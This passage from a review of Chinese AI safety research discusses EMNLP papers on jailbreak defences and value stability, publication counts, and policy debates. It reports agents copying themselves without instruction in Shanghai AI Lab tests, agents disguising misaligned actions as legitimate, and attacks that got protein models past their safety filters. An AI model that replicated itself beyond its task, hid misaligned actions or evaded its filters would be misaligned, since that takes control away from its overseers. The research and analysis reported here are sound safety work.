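|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 29.9 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 28.6 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 33.0% | 28.9 | 54.4 |
| Changed images only | 8.5% | 28.9 | 51.6 |
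| New reference only | 1.0% | 23.3 | 47.7 |
| Both changes | 0.5% | 24.2 | 48.2 |

The method gives strong protection but greatly reduces the models' abilities. The full method scored below ordinary DPO on all four ability tests, for both LLaVA-1.5 and the newer LLaVA-1.6. Weng and colleagues call the loss a "slight trade-off" and claim in their abstract that the method beats the alternatives on general usefulness as well as safety, but their results don't support this.

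Most of the loss in ability comes from the new reference model. Using only the changed images preserved more ability and still stopped most attacks in the table, but it was less effective against text jailbreaks. On LLaVA-1.6, 21% of text jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with 8% under the full method. The researchers trained with only one search method and left others to future work, so an attacker using a different one might succeed more often.

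*SURE* lost much less general ability, but Gou and colleagues didn't test it against the two attacks in which Weng and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the model's weights. A developer who publishes a model's weights has more reason to use the adversarial version.

### Testing whether values are stable

*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models give the same answers to the same questions about values. The paper appeared in the Main Conference, and all its authors were at Beijing Language and Culture University.

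The researchers used two existing sets of questions. One, from psychology, has 40 short portraits of people, and the model rates how similar it is to each on a six-point scale. The other has 1,613 situations in which two values conflict, and the model chooses a value and an action for each. They asked each question ten times and recorded the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once.

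| Model | Flip rate, portraits | Flip rate, choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27.0% |

The flip rate is a harsh measure. A model that gave its usual answer 93% of the time would flip on about half of the questions. A move from 5 to 6 on the portrait scale also counts the same as a move from 1 to 6, which may help explain why GLM4-9B looks completely unstable on one set and completely stable on the other.

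Mistral had a perfect score on the portraits, but after minor changes to the prompts, its answers matched the originals only about 21% of the time. When it wrote freely instead of picking a number, it kept the same stance across ten answers for just 10% of the portraits. Llama-3-8B tended to choose the second option regardless of its content, so swapping the order of the options changed about half of its choices. A questionnaire can therefore measure how a model reacts to the format as much as it measures the model's values.

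Du and colleagues also had a second copy of each model argue against the first copy's choice for up to nine rounds. Llama-3-8B changed its choice in 91.9% of the conflict situations after one round. The models' stated confidence was a poor predictor of which choices would hold, since its correlation with consistency ranged from −0.36 to 0.30.

Some of the apparent instability is a failure to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B never entered the debate on 42.5% of the portraits, often because its first answer was in the wrong format. In the free-writing test, models sometimes just repeated the prompt. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to larger models, which may well make fewer of these mistakes.

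Most of the models chose actions that fit the values they had picked. Du and colleagues had told the models to choose an action based on the value they had just named, which makes agreement much easier. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, the award-winning paper that found frequent mismatches.

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may make a bad choice: it learned the wrong values, or it learned the right ones and failed to act on them. According to the paper, value training can reduce the second problem but not remove it. This distinction could help researchers build on flip-rate results, because the flip rate doesn't show which problem is present, and the two would need different remedies.

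## What the program shows about safety research in China

Chinese institutions produce a lot of technical safety research, and it covers a wider range of topics than their EMNLP papers suggest. Those papers are mostly about harmful outputs, a common focus at language conferences. Chinese research on frontier risks is easier to find in preprints and technical reports. These risks are the severe harms that the most capable models might cause, such as help with weapons or loss of human control.

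### Two views of the research

In *Chinese AI*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Brian Tse says Chinese universities are doing more safety research on the same catastrophic risks that worry researchers elsewhere. Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that tracks and promotes AI safety work in China. Its counts of this work are the main evidence that Chinese academia has become a major producer of safety research.

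Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, many of them from 11 key research groups. The July 2026 edition reports 57 papers for April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That edition lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities.

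The monthly number of safety papers nearly quadrupled in two years, but the early figure is an average and the later ones are for single months, which conference deadlines can inflate. The growth also may not show a turn toward safety, because safety papers may have increased along with papers on other topics. The monthly count rose by 58% from June 2025 to April 2026, while submissions to ACL had grown by 70% in the year to 2025.

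Skeptics point to the meaning of "safety" in China, where the usual word, *anquan*, also covers security. Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the Communist Party's immediate concern is whether AI weakens its control over information and social order. She says Chinese companies worry more about politically sensitive output that could endanger their business than about future catastrophes. She accepts that China has people working on frontier risks, but thinks they have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly describes Chinese and foreign ideas of safe AI as fundamentally different.

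Some of the best evidence for the skeptics comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that compared safety benchmarks in November 2025. It found that foreign tests tended to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focused more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, according to issue 24 of Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

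Most of this criticism is about the government and companies, not universities, but an old forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, criticized academics. Its author dismissed safety statements in Chinese papers as a way to get published and knew of only one group in China doing technical alignment work. That number is long out of date, but the suspicion about motives is harder to test.

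Both views could be right, because a country can publish many safety papers even if few of them deal with severe harms. The main disagreement is over how many do.

### What the EMNLP papers are about

Four of the five papers described above study how to keep models refusing harmful requests, and the fifth tests whether models give stable answers about values. None tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon, deceive the people overseeing it or resist being shut down. Sets of harmful requests such as HarmBench include some about weapons, but the researchers measured whether the model complied, not how much its answer would help an attacker.

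The skeptics describe the subjects of these papers correctly, but China's content rules are a poor explanation for that choice of subjects. The four defense papers use public English-language test sets that foreign groups also use, and none is about political content that is sensitive in China. A model could therefore pass all of these tests and still break Chinese rules.

Publishing incentives explain the choice better. A jailbreak defense can be described in eight pages, tested on small open models and compared with earlier defenses on existing benchmarks. Researchers in North Carolina and Beijing share these incentives. The NC State researchers froze neurons to preserve refusals, while Li and colleagues worked on the same problem by filtering the fine-tuning data.

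A survey of the wider field also suggests that the emphasis isn't peculiar to China. Yong and colleagues sorted safety papers from ACL conferences and workshops by topic and had no category for frontier risks. If few researchers from any country present such work at these conferences, its absence from the Chinese papers is weak evidence of Chinese priorities. To find out whether Chinese groups differ from others, someone would have to classify all the EMNLP safety papers by subject and compare those from Chinese institutions with the rest. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

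### Safety research published elsewhere

Issue 23 of AI Safety in China lists 13 technical papers by Chinese researchers from June to September 2025, shortly before EMNLP. Judging by their titles and Concordia's summaries, about half deal with severe or unusual dangers: harmful proteins, self-replicating agents, hazardous knowledge, "extreme threat models" and agents that become unsafe as they modify themselves. The others cover topics such as jailbreaks, malicious fine-tuning and the inner workings of models, and would fit in at EMNLP.

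This was a selection, so it can't show what share of Chinese safety research concerns severe harms, but it suggests that Concordia defines relevant work broadly. If its monthly counts follow the same definition, the 57 papers from April 2026 are not all about weapons or loss of control.

#### Agents that copy themselves

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab), a state-backed institute, tested whether AI agents would make copies of themselves without being told to. Its paper, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), uses two situations. In one, demand on a service suddenly rises, and an agent could copy itself to keep up. In the other, the agent's computing resources are cut.

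The researchers split self-replication into four stages:

1. The agent recognizes that the situation calls for action.
2. It forms an intention to replicate.
3. It creates a working copy.
4. It checks that the copy has achieved its purpose.

Over half of the 21 models showed a tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication".

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from July 2025, describes a related experiment. The agents ran ordinary services on a computing cluster and had real tools for starting new copies of software, but their instructions didn't mention replication. Earlier studies had focused mostly on whether an agent could copy itself, and this one also examined what would lead it to do so.

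Starting more copies of an overloaded service is a normal thing for a human engineer to do, and the agents in these results had the tools for it. Copying that gets out of control is a real safety problem, but it is closer to an employee overusing a company account than to a model trying to escape, though the results are easy to misread that way.

#### Proteins and cyberattacks

Another paper in issue 23, *SafeProtein*, tests protein foundation models, which learn patterns in known proteins and can generate new ones. Researchers at Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton collected 429 toxic and viral proteins that experiments had confirmed were harmful. They tried to get the models to reproduce these proteins despite safety filters, and succeeded up to 70% of the time. The proteins were already known, so the result doesn't show that the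 models can invent new toxins. It also doesn't show that anyone could make one in a laboratory.

A few months later, issue 24 featured PACEbench, a test of hacking ability from Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It uses real defensive software and networks of several computers, where the attacker doesn't know which ones are vulnerable. Seven models managed some simple attacks, but none got past the defenses. The researchers concluded that models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks.

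That conclusion applied to the models of 2025. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices on Concordia's risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

#### Why a language conference misses this work

Shanghai AI Lab posted the self-replication paper as a preprint in September 2025, after EMNLP had sent out its acceptance decisions. Issue 23 lists eight papers without a summary and marks seven of them as preprints. Concordia's summaries of the other five don't name a conference or journal. Some of the 13 may have appeared at a conference before or since.

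The May submission deadline alone would keep much of this work out of EMNLP 2025. A report that covers many kinds of risk would also have to drop most of its experiments to fit the eight-page limit.

A paper's subject also affects where it is submitted. Language conferences accept some work on protein models because the methods are similar, but that work can also go to machine learning or biology venues. Someone who tests models' hacking ability may prefer a security conference. A large laboratory can also publish a report itself and still find readers, which is harder for a doctoral student.

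EMNLP therefore undercounts frontier-risk research from every country, and it is hard to say whether it undercounts China's more. American companies often publish their tests for dangerous abilities in reports that accompany new models. Chinese companies rarely publish safety results for specific models. The research firm SemiAnalysis found such results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results by launch. The companies may have run private tests, but the public record of Chinese safety research depends heavily on universities and state-backed laboratories.

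The research topics are also changing. Concordia's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026) describes a wave of Chinese papers on AI agent failures. In these papers, some agents put finishing a task ahead of safety, and some disguised misaligned actions as legitimate.

### Chinese authors mostly study safety in English

So far there is little sign at ACL conferences of much more testing in Chinese, though a large Chinese presence in safety research might lead to it.

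In a Main Conference paper, Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 safety papers, which they found by keyword, and recorded by hand which languages each one studied. Chinese was the second most studied language, but it appeared only about a tenth as often as English. It appeared mostly in papers that covered several languages, so few researchers had focused on the safety of models in Chinese. The gap between English and other languages grew over the period the survey covered.

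The survey didn't count papers by the authors' country, but a rough calculation is possible. With a ratio of ten to one, at most about 30 of the 300 papers studied Chinese. If authors in China wrote a fifth of the 300, or 60 papers, at least about half of those would not have studied Chinese, even if every paper on Chinese was theirs. A fifth is probably low for the later years of the survey, since China's share of ACL first authors was well above that by 2024.

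*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a later review, criticizes this survey and similar ones for not following a formal systematic method, with explicit research questions and rules for including papers. Keyword searches can miss relevant work, and many papers on English don't name the language they study, which makes it harder to classify papers by language. These problems could shift the ratio somewhat, but they are unlikely to produce a tenfold gap. A more serious limitation is that the survey covered only ACL venues, because the Chinese tests for compliance with domestic law that CAICT described may well be in Chinese and appear elsewhere.

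Researchers have practical reasons to prefer English. The best-known benchmarks are in English, reviewers from many countries can read the examples, and a new defense has to be compared with older ones on the same data. Models tend to be safer in English than in languages with little training data. In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use what a model has learned about safety in English to protect it against jailbreaks in other languages.

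Tests in English don't measure how well a model handles Chinese slang, wordplay or locally sensitive subjects. A paper from Beijing that uses HarmBench, which is in English, adds to general knowledge about refusals, but it adds hardly more to knowledge about safety in Chinese than the same paper from Boston would.

### Institutions and standards

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls CnAISDA's emergence a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China.

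Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the association as a loose network with no secretariat. Unlike the British and American AI safety institutes, it is not a new government agency. It has represented China in international discussions more than it has done its own research, and its members still do the technical work.

Standards may influence companies more directly. TC260, a national committee that writes AI and cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines for AI emergencies in September 2025. They cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, but not loss of control. Two months later, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-low priority. It considered the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

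Official attention to frontier risks has since increased. A new TC260 group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, first met in March 2026. Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to issue 26 of AI Safety in China. His role as chair gave the laboratory that ran the self-replication tests a direct way to influence national standards. By September 2026, the latest version of China's AI safety governance framework recognized both loss of control and biological risks from AI, as Lee acknowledges.

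Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 report which found that political requirements had increasingly become part of China's technical standards for generative AI. The same standards system can therefore cover both censorship and catastrophic risk, and a Chinese document about "AI safety" may be about either or both.

Chinese safety research is also partly international. At least three of the 13 papers in issue 23 had co-authors at foreign institutions, including Stanford, Princeton, Case Western Reserve and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Such partnerships have become riskier. The US put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in March 2025. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but its limits are unclear enough to discourage some researchers.

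### Is the field less mature than the American one?

Elmgren, Singer and Guest argue in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, October 2025) that the signs are promising but there is still little substance. They consider Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework and tests a significant step, because Chinese researchers had previously done little work on risks such as strategic deception or the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The lab used evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

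Elmgren and colleagues point out, however, that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed them in July 2025. None of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance was also patchy among companies elsewhere. Elmgren and colleagues conclude that AI safety in China is "far less mature" than in the US, in both technical work and policy.

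There seems to be no direct reply to their article, but Nathan Labenz offers a counterargument in *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He argues that most of the safety gap between the two countries disappears if OpenAI and Anthropic are left out. This helps show where the gap lies but doesn't remove it, because those two companies do a lot of the American work on frontier risks and have access to the strongest models.

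If Labenz is right, Chinese universities may be close to American ones in safety research while Chinese companies are well behind. EMNLP would then show Chinese safety research at its strongest, because universities write so many of the conference's papers.

Funding may also keep Chinese safety research close to the subjects that conferences favor. According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues in an October 2026 essay that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs. Researchers who want to work on safety therefore have good reason to join a university or a large laboratory, and at a university they usually need publications. Running 21 models as agents on realistic computing infrastructure takes more money and engineering than testing a jailbreak defense. Shanghai AI Lab, which could afford it, co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's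 2026 report.
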